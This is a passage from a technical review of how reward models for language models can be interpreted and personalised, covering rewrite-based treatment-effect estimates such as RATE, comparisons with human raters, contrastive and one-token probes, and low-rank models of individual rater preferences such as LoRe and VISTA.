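In all four cities, the interaction of all four inputs was the largest contributor or among the largest, groups of three also contributed substantially, and single inputs contributed little. Noise spread evenly over the terms would produce much the same pattern. Hammoud and colleagues used a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, which should reduce the effect of noise but may not remove it. Their neural network, trained on the full set of votes, was right on 59% of all votes but only 48% of held-out votes, so overfitting is a real possibility with these data.

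The four weather variables are also correlated, so Hammoud and colleagues used a Rosenblatt transformation to make them independent. It replaces each variable in turn with the part that the earlier ones don't predict, so the indices can depend on the order. The transformation probably doesn't explain the difference between votes and formulas, since both used the same weather data and the formulas showed almost no interactions. A more informative test would be to add random noise to a heat-stress formula's output until a polynomial predicted it no better than it predicts the votes. If large interactions then appeared in the formula's indices too, the difference would reflect noise in the votes and wouldn't be evidence about how people perceive heat.

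## Testing one attribute at a time by rewriting responses

An analyst can change the text itself instead of measuring how the score responds to small changes in a hidden state. If a language model rewrites a response to be more polite and changes nothing else, the difference in score shows how much the reward model responds to politeness. This method doesn't require access to the weights, and people can judge the same pairs of texts.

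### Associations and effects

The simplest way to check whether a reward model favours polite responses is to label responses as polite or not and compare the average scores, but this comparison also picks up the effects of attributes correlated with politeness. Suppose again that the reward equals accuracy, and that accuracy and politeness have a correlation of 0.6. Responses of above-average politeness then score about 0.96 higher on average than the rest, because they tend to be more accurate. A regression that includes accuracy would remove this difference, but regression can correct only for attributes that someone has measured.

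The average treatment effect (ATE) avoids the problem by comparing two versions of the same response:

ATE = E[r(Y(1)) − r(Y(0))],

where Y(1) has the attribute, Y(0) lacks it, and the two are otherwise identical. In the example, the ATE of politeness is zero. A dataset contains only one version of each response, so the analyst has to produce the other.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) also averages the effect separately over responses that originally had the attribute (the effect on the treated, or ATT) and those that lacked it (the effect on the untreated, or ATU). The running example, r = x₁ − x₂², shows why this is useful. Suppose we lengthen every response that is too short and shorten every response that is too long, each by one unit. On average, the longer version scores 0.60 higher among the short responses and 0.60 lower among the long ones. The ATE is therefore zero,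 even though length matters in both groups.

### Rewriting twice

When a language model rewrites a response to change one attribute, it usually changes others too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whichever attribute it was supposed to change. If a reward model gives lower scores to responses with typos, the difference in score between an original and its rewrite includes the effect of correcting them.

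RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, deals with this by rewriting each response twice:

1. Tell a language model to flip the attribute and change nothing else.
2. Tell it to flip the attribute back in the rewritten text.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
4. Average these differences over all responses for the ATE, or over one of the two groups for the ATT or ATU.

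The original's score does not enter the calculation. Both rewrites have corrected typos, so the effect of the correction cancels.

In one test, the attribute was whether a film review opens with a vowel, which should not affect its score. Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that did open with a vowel. They print the rewards for two reviews, the first with typos in 30% of its words:

| | Opens with a vowel, has typos | Opens with a consonant, no added typos |
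|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| First rewrite (opening flipped) | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| Second rewrite (flipped back) | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Effect of a vowel, original against first rewrite | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Effect of a vowel, first against second rewrite | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Comparing the two original reviews suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. Rewriting once and averaging over the two reviews gives a drop of 1.0 points, and rewriting twice gives a drop of 0.05.

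Because tidying raises the score of the first rewrite, comparing a response with a single rewrite overestimates an attribute's effect when the rewrite adds the attribute and underestimates it when the rewrite removes the attribute. If both groups are the same size and gain equally from tidying, these errors cancel in the ATE, but not in the ATT or ATU. In the typo test they don't cancel even in the ATE, because only one group had typos to correct.

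The same thing happens with ordinary text. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum, along with GPT-4o's longer or shorter rewrites and ArmoRM's scores. One answer, about video games, begins in lower case. When GPT-4o lengthened it, it also polished the prose, and the score rose from 0.117 to 0.155. Shortening it again kept the polish, and the score fell only to 0.147. Over the eight answers, the average effect of being longer is 0.019 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, and 0.002 when the first rewrite is compared with the second. Eight answers are too few to estimate ArmoRM's response to length, but they show how large the correction from a second rewrite can be.

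### When side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. Let W be the attribute, Z the features that rewriting never changes, and ξ the features that it may change by accident. The first assumption is that the rewriter draws the new ξ from the same distribution whether it is adding the attribute or removing it. The second is that side effects add to the reward without interacting with anything else:

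r = a(W, Z) + b(ξ).

If ξ′ and ξ″ are the accidental features after the first and second rewrites, the expected difference for a response that began with the attribute is

a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + E[b(ξ″)] − E[b(ξ′)].

The last two terms are equal by the first assumption, which leaves only the effect of W.

The second assumption is again a form of linearity. The functions a and b can be nonlinear, but their contributions to the score must be additive. Suppose a confident tone raises the score by 2 in a tidy response and by 0 in one full of typos, and half of the responses are full of typos. The true ATE is 1, but RATE would estimate 2 because it compares only tidied texts.

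The first assumption is probably harder to satisfy for attributes closely tied to content. In one printed example, the instruction to make an answer negative changed a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do into a list of what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, and rose to 0.109 when the sentiment was flipped back. RATE would count the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, although the negative version probably no longer answers the question. Rewriting twice can't correct this, because the second rewrite restores the meaning that the first one reversed.

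Rewriting twice works better when the side effect of the first rewrite persists in the second. In another original reply, the writer said they did not understand the term "task rabbit". When asked to make the reply positive, GPT-4o added an explanation of what the company does, and it kept the explanation when asked to make the reply negative again. The apparent effect of sentiment fell from 0.031 with one rewrite to 0.014 with two.

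Some attributes have no clear meaning for some texts. One rewrite turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". The wording of the instruction also matters, since "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" describe different changes. Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until the rewrites look right, so the analyst has to judge whether a rewrite has changed only the intended attribute.

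### Tests of RATE and results for public reward models

Reber and colleagues repeated the vowel test with typos in a growing share of words. As that share grew, comparing groups of original responses and rewriting each response once both gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect of an opening vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

A second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Its score should depend on whether a film review is positive, not on its length. Across samples, the share of positive reviews that were long varied from 50% to 100%, with the opposite pattern among negative reviews. As the correlation between length and sentiment grew, the simple comparison of groups gave increasingly large estimates of length's effect. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, while RATE's estimate did not change.

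The true effect is close to zero in both tests, so a method that always returned zero would pass them. Reber and colleagues also ran a third test, in which the effect should be positive. They measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score while increasing the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the data, which should not change the effect. The simple comparison's estimate grew with the correlation, while both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates. The true size of this effect is unknown, so the test shows that RATE is stable but not that it is accurate.

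They then applied RATE to ArmoRM and two other public reward models, FsfairX and OffsetBias. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. OffsetBias's developers built it to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including a preference for longer responses. By RATE's estimates, it improves on FsfairX less than the simple comparison suggests, and it may penalise complexity.

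Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons. This seems right if length bias means preferring more words with the same content. But longer answers often have more content, and a reward model that favours the extra content will still score them higher. An average near zero could also hide opposite effects on short and long answers, as in the running example, so it helps to check the ATT and ATU for length before concluding that a model ignores length.

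### Showing rewritten pairs to people

People can't score each text precisely, but they can choose between two rewrites. They should compare the first rewrite with the second, not with the original, because otherwise they may choose whichever text is tidier. If 60% of choices go to the version with the attribute, and the effect is the same for every pair and person, the effect is 0.41 points of reward under the Bradley–Terry model.

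*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses RATE's double rewrites to compare people with four reward models trained on the same data. It tests length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For each attribute, the paper reports skew, which is how often a judge prefers the version with more of the attribute, and miscalibration, which is how often the reward model's choice differs from the human majority.

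The models were closest to people on lists, where they disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, and favoured both far more often than people did. For sycophancy, the reward models had about the same skew as people, but three commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

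Miscalibration is harder to interpret than skew. If people have no preference between two versions, the majority vote is nearly random, and even a perfect model would disagree with it about half the time. The reward models' disagreement of about 40% on sycophancy could be mostly such noise. Participants could also answer "Tie", and the paper's formula counts any pair without a majority for the altered version as a vote against that version. A majority vote also exaggerates weak preferences, since three people who each choose one version with a probability of 60% will produce a majority for it 65% of the time. With 100 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

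Bharadwaj and colleagues also show that associations in existing data can be a poor guide to effects on people. They examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one response contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, which suggests a slight preference for jargon. In the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, people's choices were less strongly related to jargon than in the training data, but more strongly related to lists. The researchers suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two texts. If so, an effect measured with rewritten pairs may not carry over to ordinary pairs, which differ in many ways at once.

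### Rewrites that reverse a choice

RATE averages over many responses, whereas contrastive explanations show what would have changed one particular choice. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley et al., 2024) starts from a pair of responses and a fixed list of 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in both responses, then rewrites the preferred response to be worse on that attribute and the rejected response to be better. A rewrite that reverses the reward model's choice is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual.

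In the running example, response A (x₁ = 1.0, x₂ = 0.5) has a reward of 0.75 and response B (x₁ = 1.2, x₂ = 1.5) has a reward of −1.05, so A is preferred. Lowering A's accuracy by one point reduces its reward to −0.25, which is still higher than B's. This rewrite is a semifactual because it leaves the preference unchanged. Bringing B to the ideal length raises its reward to 1.2, which is higher than A's original reward. This rewrite is a counterfactual because it reverses the preference.

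The share of pairs in which rewriting an attribute reverses a reward model's choice roughly measures the model's sensitivity to that attribute. Jiang and colleagues compared three small open reward models in this way. On a dataset of pairs about harmful requests, two of the models had similar rankings of attributes by sensitivity when the rewrite made the preferred response worse, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The third, the only one trained on that dataset, had correlations of 0.16 and 0.10 with the others. It was most sensitive to harmlessness and to whether the response avoided answering. This is encouraging, because the method detected a known difference in training. Less desirably, the third model gave a refusal to help with betting on dog fights a higher score after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user.

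The reversal rate depends on the pairs as well as on the model. A change worth one point reverses exactly the choices with a gap of less than one point, so a dataset of close pairs makes every attribute look important. Jiang and colleagues found that sensitivities varied between datasets and between the two directions of rewriting. Their method also rewrites only once, so it doesn't correct for tidying. On HelpSteer2, whose responses are long, it found counterfactuals for both responses in only 33% of pairs, compared with 4% when GPT-4o rewrote the responses at random.

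### Scoring every one-word answer

Restricting answers to a single token lets researchers test every possible answer without a rewriter or sampling. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 each, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

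Two models from the same developer gave their top scores to different answers, one to "LOVE" and the other to "freedom". The first gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violent crimes, while the second gave many of its lowest to fragments of computer code. Both also ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues think this is because such words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data.

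The models scored positive words higher when the question asked for "the greatest thing ever" and negative words higher when it asked for "the worst thing ever". An average over both questions could therefore show little effect of sentiment, even though the models respond to it strongly.

The search also found that scores vary with how common a word is in English, an attribute few analysts would have thought to list. With sentiment held constant, eight of the ten models scored more common words significantly higher on the "worst" question, five did on "greatest" and two on "best". This association does not estimate a treatment effect, because common and rare words differ in many other ways.

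To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used data from a website where more than 12,000 people had made 1.8 million pairwise choices between things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The models' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked around 200th for humans and, on average, around 6,600th for the models. Some disagreement is expected because the website's users are not a representative sample, saw pictures and answered a differently worded question, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large. One-word answers are also very different from the texts that reward models usually score, so these findings may not carry over to full responses.

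### Training on rewritten responses

Developers can also use rewrites to change what a reward model depends on. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that should determine how good an answer to a given question is, such as factuality. It then rewrites a weak answer to improve one of these attributes, or a strong answer to worsen one, and the better version in each pair is labeled as preferred.

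Crome also needs to teach the reward model what to ignore, without a list of unwanted attributes. It does this by attaching two answers to an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. Neither answer is relevant any more, so differences in length or style should not matter. If Δ is the gap between the two scores, the loss for such a pair is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A gap of 1.8 raises it to 1.05. (The paper prints this term with an extra minus sign, which would push the scores apart.)

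A Bradley–Terry reward model trained with Crome from Gemma-2-9B scored 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training and 83.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety questions, and it did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions. Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters texts without changing their meaning, to test a version of Crome that compares two responses directly. This version beat RRM on most of the 23 kinds of alteration, but its accuracy still dropped by 19.8% relative to its RewardBench score, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from being more accurate in general, not from being less sensitive to style. Measuring the treatment effects of length and formatting before and after training would test this more directly.

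Srivastava and colleagues show that the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of unwanted attributes. This result assumes yes-or-no attributes, perfect rewrites, and a reward made up of single attributes and products of two attributes, which are stronger conditions than their experiments depend on.

Training a reward model against an attribute can also make it disagree with people more often. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on pairs in which the rejected response had been given more of an unwanted attribute. Disagreement with people fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not been favouring those last two attributes more than people did. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar result for length, in which two methods of reducing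 its influence more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer response. Developers should therefore measure an attribute's effect on people before training a reward model to ignore it.

### Interactions and unlisted attributes

An attribute can affect the reward even if its average treatment effect (ATE) is zero. Suppose a reward model gives an extra point to confident answers that are right and to hesitant answers that are wrong. Confidence then raises the score by 1 for right answers and lowers it by 1 for wrong ones. The ATE of confidence is zero if half the answers are right, and the ATE of correctness is zero if half the answers are confident.

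To detect this, the analyst can produce all four combinations of the two attributes and compute

r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0),

which is 2 in this example and would be 0 if the effects simply added up. All four texts should go through the same number of rewrites, so that they are equally tidy. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since 19 attributes form 171 pairs. A cheaper first step is to plot the effect of one attribute against the others across responses, which needs no new rewrites.

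Rewriting also can't test an attribute that nobody has proposed. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose attributes for each pair of responses instead of using a fixed list. It adds each attribute to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An attribute passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Requiring both gives some protection against side effects of rewriting. For example, if rewriting also tidies the text, which adds b points to every rewrite, and the attribute is worth e points, the attribute passes only when e is larger than b.

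He and colleagues train the proposing model to favour attributes that pass the test. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of its proposals passed, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for contrastive explanations. The comparison favours the trained model because it learned from the same kind of test.

A list of attributes that pass the test may still be incomplete. One way to check is to add all of them to the lower-scoring response at once. If its score is still well below the other response's, the reward model is probably responding to something not on the list, or the attributes interact.

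## Separating the preferences of individual raters

Regressions on pooled choices and tests with rewritten responses both describe an average over raters, which may not resemble any single rater. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A developer who doesn't distinguish between users can always give the first answer, which disappoints 49% of them every time, or alternate, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A developer who knew which users shared a preference could give each group the answer it prefers.

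### What pooled choices hide

Suppose two responses differ only in length, by one unit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater whose coefficient for length is 1 chooses the longer one 73% of the time, and a rater whose coefficient is −1 chooses it 27% of the time. If there are equal numbers of each kind of rater, the longer response gets 50% of the pooled choices, just as it would if nobody cared about length.

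| Raters' coefficients for length | Longer response chosen | Pooled coefficient | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| half 1, half −1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| half 0.5, half 3.5 | 80% | 1.37 | 2 |
| 60% of raters 0.2, 40% of raters −2 | 38% | −0.50 | −0.68 |

In the second row, all raters prefer longer responses, but some have much stronger preferences than others. Those raters already choose the longer response 97% of the time, so their strong preference can't raise the pooled percentage much further, and the pooled coefficient is smaller than the average of the individual coefficients. The pooled coefficient also depends on which pairs the raters see. When the responses differ by two units, the same raters give a pooled coefficient of only 0.93 per unit. Pooled choices therefore need not follow the Bradley–Terry model even if every rater does.

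In the third row, most raters slightly prefer longer responses, but the pooled coefficient is negative because a minority strongly dislikes them.

Pooling can also favour a response that is no rater's ideal. In the running example, r = x₁ − x₂², half the raters might have an ideal length of x₂ = 1 and the other half x₂ = −1. A response with x₂ = 0 would then beat an equally accurate response at either ideal length in 61% of pooled choices.

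To detect such differences, the analyst needs to know who made each choice and needs at least two choices from each person. With one choice per person, raters split equally between coefficients of 1 and −1 produce the same data as raters who are all indifferent. If each rater judges two pairs like the one above, the split raters choose the longer response both times or the shorter one both times in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for indifferent raters.

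### Shared features and individual weights

Fitting a separate reward model to each rater would take far more choices than most people will make. The low-rank model assumes that raters share a set of reward features and differ only in how they weight them:

r_u(x) = w_u'f(x),

where f(x) is a list of k numbers describing a response and w_u holds the k weights of rater u. If we arrange all the rewards in a table with one row per rater and one column per response, the table is the product of a matrix of weights and a matrix of features, so its rank is at most k. Recommendation systems use the same idea to predict ratings. Barreto and colleagues proposed this form for reward models at about the same time as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*.

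The linearity concerns only the weights. The features can be any function of the text, and a neural network usually computes them. Training adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together to minimise the average of

−log σ(w_u'(f(chosen) − f(rejected))).

The loss multiplies unknown weights by unknown features, so it isn't convex, and different starting points can lead to different solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues start from a singular value decomposition of the table of choices, which gives the table's best rank-k approximation, and penalise large weights. Results varied more between training runs when they left out either step.

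This starting point requires several raters to judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants rarely did, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate raters and add judgements, giving 50 per prompt. They call the learning problem ill-posed without such overlap. This claim seems too strong, because the network computes features from text, so people who judged different responses still provide evidence about the same features. Bose and colleagues trained on PRISM's original choices.

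The features are not unique. For any invertible k × k matrix R,

w_u'f(x) = (w_u'R⁻¹)(R f(x)),

so R f(x) is an equally good set of features if we adjust the weights to match. This allows more than the rotation of axes described earlier, since R can also stretch the features or change the angles between them. Training might return "accuracy plus brevity" and "accuracy plus twice brevity" instead of accuracy and brevity. The choices determine only which reward functions the features can produce. Penalising large weights removes some of this freedom, but not all of it.

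### Directions used by one rater and differences between raters

The number of shared features is different from the number of input directions that any one rater's reward depends on. Variants of the running example show how far apart they can be:

| Reward of rater u | Directions one rater uses | Shared features needed | Dimensions along which raters differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_u(x₁ − x₂²) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
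| a_u x₁ − b_u x₂² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ − (x₂ − c_u)² | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| w_u'x, with ten features | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Raters in the first row differ only in decisiveness. In the third row, each has their own ideal length c_u. Expanding the square gives

(x₁ − x₂²) + 2c_u x₂ − c_u²,

and the last term cancels in every comparison. The shared features are therefore x₁ − x₂², which everyone weights equally, and x₂, whose weight varies.

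In the last row, each rater's reward changes along a single direction, but the raters' directions together span all ten dimensions. An analyst who averages the raters' individual gradient matrices would find ten directions and might wrongly conclude that each rater's preferences are complicated.

### Estimating a new rater's weights

After training, the analyst keeps the features fixed and asks a new rater to compare some pairs. Fitting the rater's k weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences, which is a convex problem. If the features are standardised and the pairs are random, the standard error of each weight after 30 choices is at least about 0.26.

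Selecting the pairs of responses carefully reduces the number of choices a rater has to make. Shenfeld and colleagues select the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the rater's choices so far. If the earlier pairs differed mainly in accuracy, the next one would differ mainly in something else, such as length. In their experiments, 15 pairs selected this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

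Another test of the method used 28 volunteers and features learned from simulated raters. Each volunteer's first 15 choices were used to fit their weights on these features. In the next 15, they chose between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalised version. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). Some of this advantage could come from changes that most people would like, rather than from matching individual preferences. Showing each volunteer some answers personalised for someone else would have separated the two explanations.

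### More raters or more choices per rater?

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. With n choices from each of m raters, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

They scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. V_within is the average variance of the loss among one rater's choices, and V_between is the variance of the average loss between raters. More choices per rater reduce only the first term, so differences between raters leave an error that only more raters can reduce. For illustration, if V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the bound is:

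| Raters | Choices per rater | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

This version applies to a model fixed in advance. The version for a trained model adds a term for the model's complexity but depends similarly on m and n.

For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest with one choice per rater. But that is too few to learn individual weights, because a single choice can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. The bound limits the gap between training loss and population loss, but doesn't show whether the data are enough to learn how raters differ. A modest number of choices from each of many raters seems the best compromise.

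### Reward features on simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on UltraFeedback, replacing its preference labels with those of simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs. The model never received these properties. It learned 32 features of its own from the choices of 60 raters, and then had to predict the choices of 500 new ones:

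| Choices from each new rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled reward model, which makes the same predictions for everyone, scored 62.6%. Personalising therefore made predictions worse when there were five choices or fewer. A natural remedy is to penalise differences from the average rater's weights, so that the estimate for a new rater starts at the pooled preference and moves away only as evidence accumulates.

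Refitting only the pooled model's last layer to ten choices from each new rater gave 62.9% accuracy. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without regard to who is choosing don't capture how raters differ. This may be right, but the refitted layer had 1,024 weights, too many to estimate well from ten choices, whatever the features were. Reducing the pooled features to 32 principal components first would have made the comparison fairer.

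The simulated raters fit the low-rank model by construction, so the experiment shows that the method works when its main assumption holds. Barreto and colleagues also used public reward models as raters, training on all but one and predicting the preferences of the one left out. After they removed the pairs on which nearly all the raters agreed, their model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases.

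### LoRe

LoRe makes the features linear as well. It sets f(x) = A e(x), where A is a learned matrix and e(x) is a 4,096-dimensional hidden state from a frozen Skywork reward model. Rater u's reward is then w_u'A e(x), which depends on the hidden state only along the direction A'w_u. With 10 features and 643 raters, LoRe has about 47,000 learned parameters, while a separate linear head for each rater would need 2.6 million.

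LoRe also requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Every rater's reward is therefore a weighted average of the k basis rewards, and the model can't represent a rater whose preferences lie outside the range of those basis rewards.

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled linear head and with PAL, an earlier method that gives each rater an ideal point in a learned space and scores responses by their distance from it. The table gives accuracy for raters who were not in the training data:

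| Dataset | Choices per new rater | Pooled | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse raters | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse raters | 9 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The raters in PersonalLLM are simulated, and each one's reward is a weighted average of ten reward models' scores, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. On the Reddit data, which come from 40 real people, LoRe beats the pooled model by only 2.4 points.

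On PRISM, whose raters are also real, LoRe gained 10 points from about four choices per person. This is surprising because five choices were too few to help in Barreto and colleagues' experiment. One possible explanation is that LoRe's features predict better than the pooled head even with the same weights for everyone. Testing LoRe with the average rater's weights, or with another rater's, would show how much of the gain comes from fitting the weights to each person.

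### VISTA

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams et al., 2026) includes both of these controls. It infers a person's values from survey answers instead of choices between chatbot responses. For the World Values Survey, it uses 5,652 respondents from the United States and Britain and turns each question into a choice between statements, such as whether or not religion is important in one's life. One network converts a person's answers into 32 numbers. A second network uses these numbers to rescale and shift the representation of each new statement before scoring it, so people can differ in more than linear weights.

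The table shows how many points of accuracy each method gained from using a person's own numbers instead of someone else's:

| Data | VISTA | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food2D, simulated tastes in food | 11.4 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| PrimeX, opinions predicted from 18 world beliefs | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| World Values Survey | 8.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

All three methods learn something about individuals, though not much on PrimeX. PAL does better than LoRe here but did worse in Bose and colleagues' tests, so the ranking of methods seems to depend on the data and perhaps on how carefully each team tuned the competing methods.

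VISTA also chooses which questions to ask. It estimates how much each remaining question would reveal about the answers it has to predict, and stops when no question would add much. Xu and colleagues tested this by using the inferred values to steer a language model's answers to the survey. About 8 of the 131 questions were enough to achieve 94% of the accuracy gain from a full set of answers, and the first two alone achieved 70%.

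This suggests that a few dimensions account for most of the usable differences between respondents, but the gain is small. In a separate test with all the answers, steering the language model with a person's own values instead of an average respondent's raised its accuracy from 63.3% to 64.9%. The same change raised the accuracy of VISTA's value model from 72.7% to 78.9%. A few questions may be enough partly because the steered model uses little of the information in the answers. Xu and colleagues caution that survey answers predict behaviour only modestly, so values inferred this way may not predict which chatbot responses a person prefers.

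### Choosing the number of shared features

The usual way to choose k is to try several values and keep the one that best predicts held-out choices. Bose and colleagues tried values from 2 to 50. The held-out data should include new raters as well as new pairs, because with enough features the model can learn a separate reward for each training rater.

Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six features on their extended version of PRISM. The singular values of the table of choices also levelled off at about six, and they suggest using this levelling-off as a shortcut for choosing k. Random choices also produce positive singular values, so a permutation test is useful here, as it was for inverse regression. If the same raters judged every pair, the analyst can subtract each pair's average choice and shuffle the choices among raters within each pair.

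The value of k that predicts best also depends on how much data each rater provides. With 40 random choices, the error variance of a standardised feature's weight is at least about 0.05. If raters' true weights on a feature have a standard deviation below 0.22, giving everyone the average weight is more accurate than estimating each person's. Shenfeld and colleagues' test used 40 choices per rater, so people may differ along more than six dimensions, but too little on the others to estimate from that much data.

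Larger values of k also don't show that preferences are complicated. Barreto and colleagues' model needed about 32 learned features to stay accurate when raters disagreed most, though the raters differed along only 13 dimensions. VISTA uses 32 numbers because training was most reliable at that size. All three runs with 32 numbers converged, compared with two of six with 16 and four of six with 64, but the best single run used 16.

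### Do people differ only in their weights?

A low-rank model with m features can reproduce the rewards of any m raters, because each feature can be one rater's reward. Assuming that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of shared features is therefore informative only if a small number of features, k, can also reproduce the rewards of new raters.

Different ideal points don't necessarily violate it. If z_u is a rater's ideal point and the reward falls with squared distance,

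−‖f(x) − z_u‖² = −‖f(x)‖² + 2z_u'f(x) − ‖z_u‖².

The last term cancels in comparisons, as it did for ideal lengths, so an ideal-point model in d dimensions is a low-rank model with d + 1 features. PAL's reward has this form, so comparing PAL with LoRe doesn't test whether weights are linear.

Other differences between people do violate the assumption. Suppose each rater ignores length up to a personal limit t_u and penalises every unit beyond it. Three different limits require three features. No finite number of features can represent a continuous range of limits exactly, although a few may come close.

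VISTA's lead over LoRe may not be evidence for such nonlinear differences, because LoRe also gained the least on Food2D, where a linear model is exactly right. The simulated people in Food2D choose according to a weighted sum of two features, spiciness and vegetarianness. LoRe's disadvantage there must have another cause, such as its restricted weights or its linear features. A cleaner test would keep one set of learned features, fit both a linear and a nonlinear function of each rater's numbers, and compare the two on new raters. Repeating this on simulated raters with linear weights would show how large a difference to expect when the linear assumption is true.

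Even a good fit doesn't show that raters differ in what they value. A rater who cares twice as much about politeness makes the same choices as one who perceives every difference in politeness as twice as large. To separate these possibilities, researchers could ask each rater to score the politeness of the responses as well as choose between them, then refit the model using each rater's own scores. If the weights become similar, the raters care about politeness to a similar degree but perceive it differently.

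## Checking whether the recovered structure holds for a nonlinear reward model

The methods described so far return directions or attributes whether or not the reward depends on only a few of them. In the running example, r = x₁ − x₂², linear regression found only accuracy (x₁), and an analyst could not tell from the coefficients that it had missed length (x₂). With a reward model, the analyst can test such a result by scoring more inputs.

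### Refitting the score on the recovered directions

The simplest test is to fit a flexible function, such as a small neural network, whose only inputs are the values W'x along the recovered directions. The analyst then measures how much of the variance in scores it explains on responses that weren't used to find W or fit the function. In the running example, a function of accuracy alone can explain at most 33% of the variance, however flexible it is, while a function of accuracy and length can explain all of it.

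A reward model gives the same input the same score every time, so noise can't be the cause of a poor fit. Either W lacks a direction, W is inaccurate, or the function is badly fitted. If the estimated length direction is off by θ degrees towards an irrelevant feature, the best possible function explains (1 + 2cos⁴θ)/3 of the variance, which is 96% at 10 degrees and 85% at 20. Human choices are noisy, so the analyst has to compare the function refitted to them with a flexible model that receives every input feature.

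Passing this test supports the recovered structure less strongly than failing it counts against it. If politeness had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, an analyst who kept length but mistook politeness for accuracy would still explain 97% of the variance. In SparseRM, random directions came within 3 points of the selected ones, so a random subspace of the same size is also worth testing.

### Changing everything outside the subspace

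If W is complete, the score should not move when W'x stays fixed and the rest of the input changes. For an input x and a changed version x*, the analyst can compute

E[(r(x) − r(x*))²] / (2 Var(r)),

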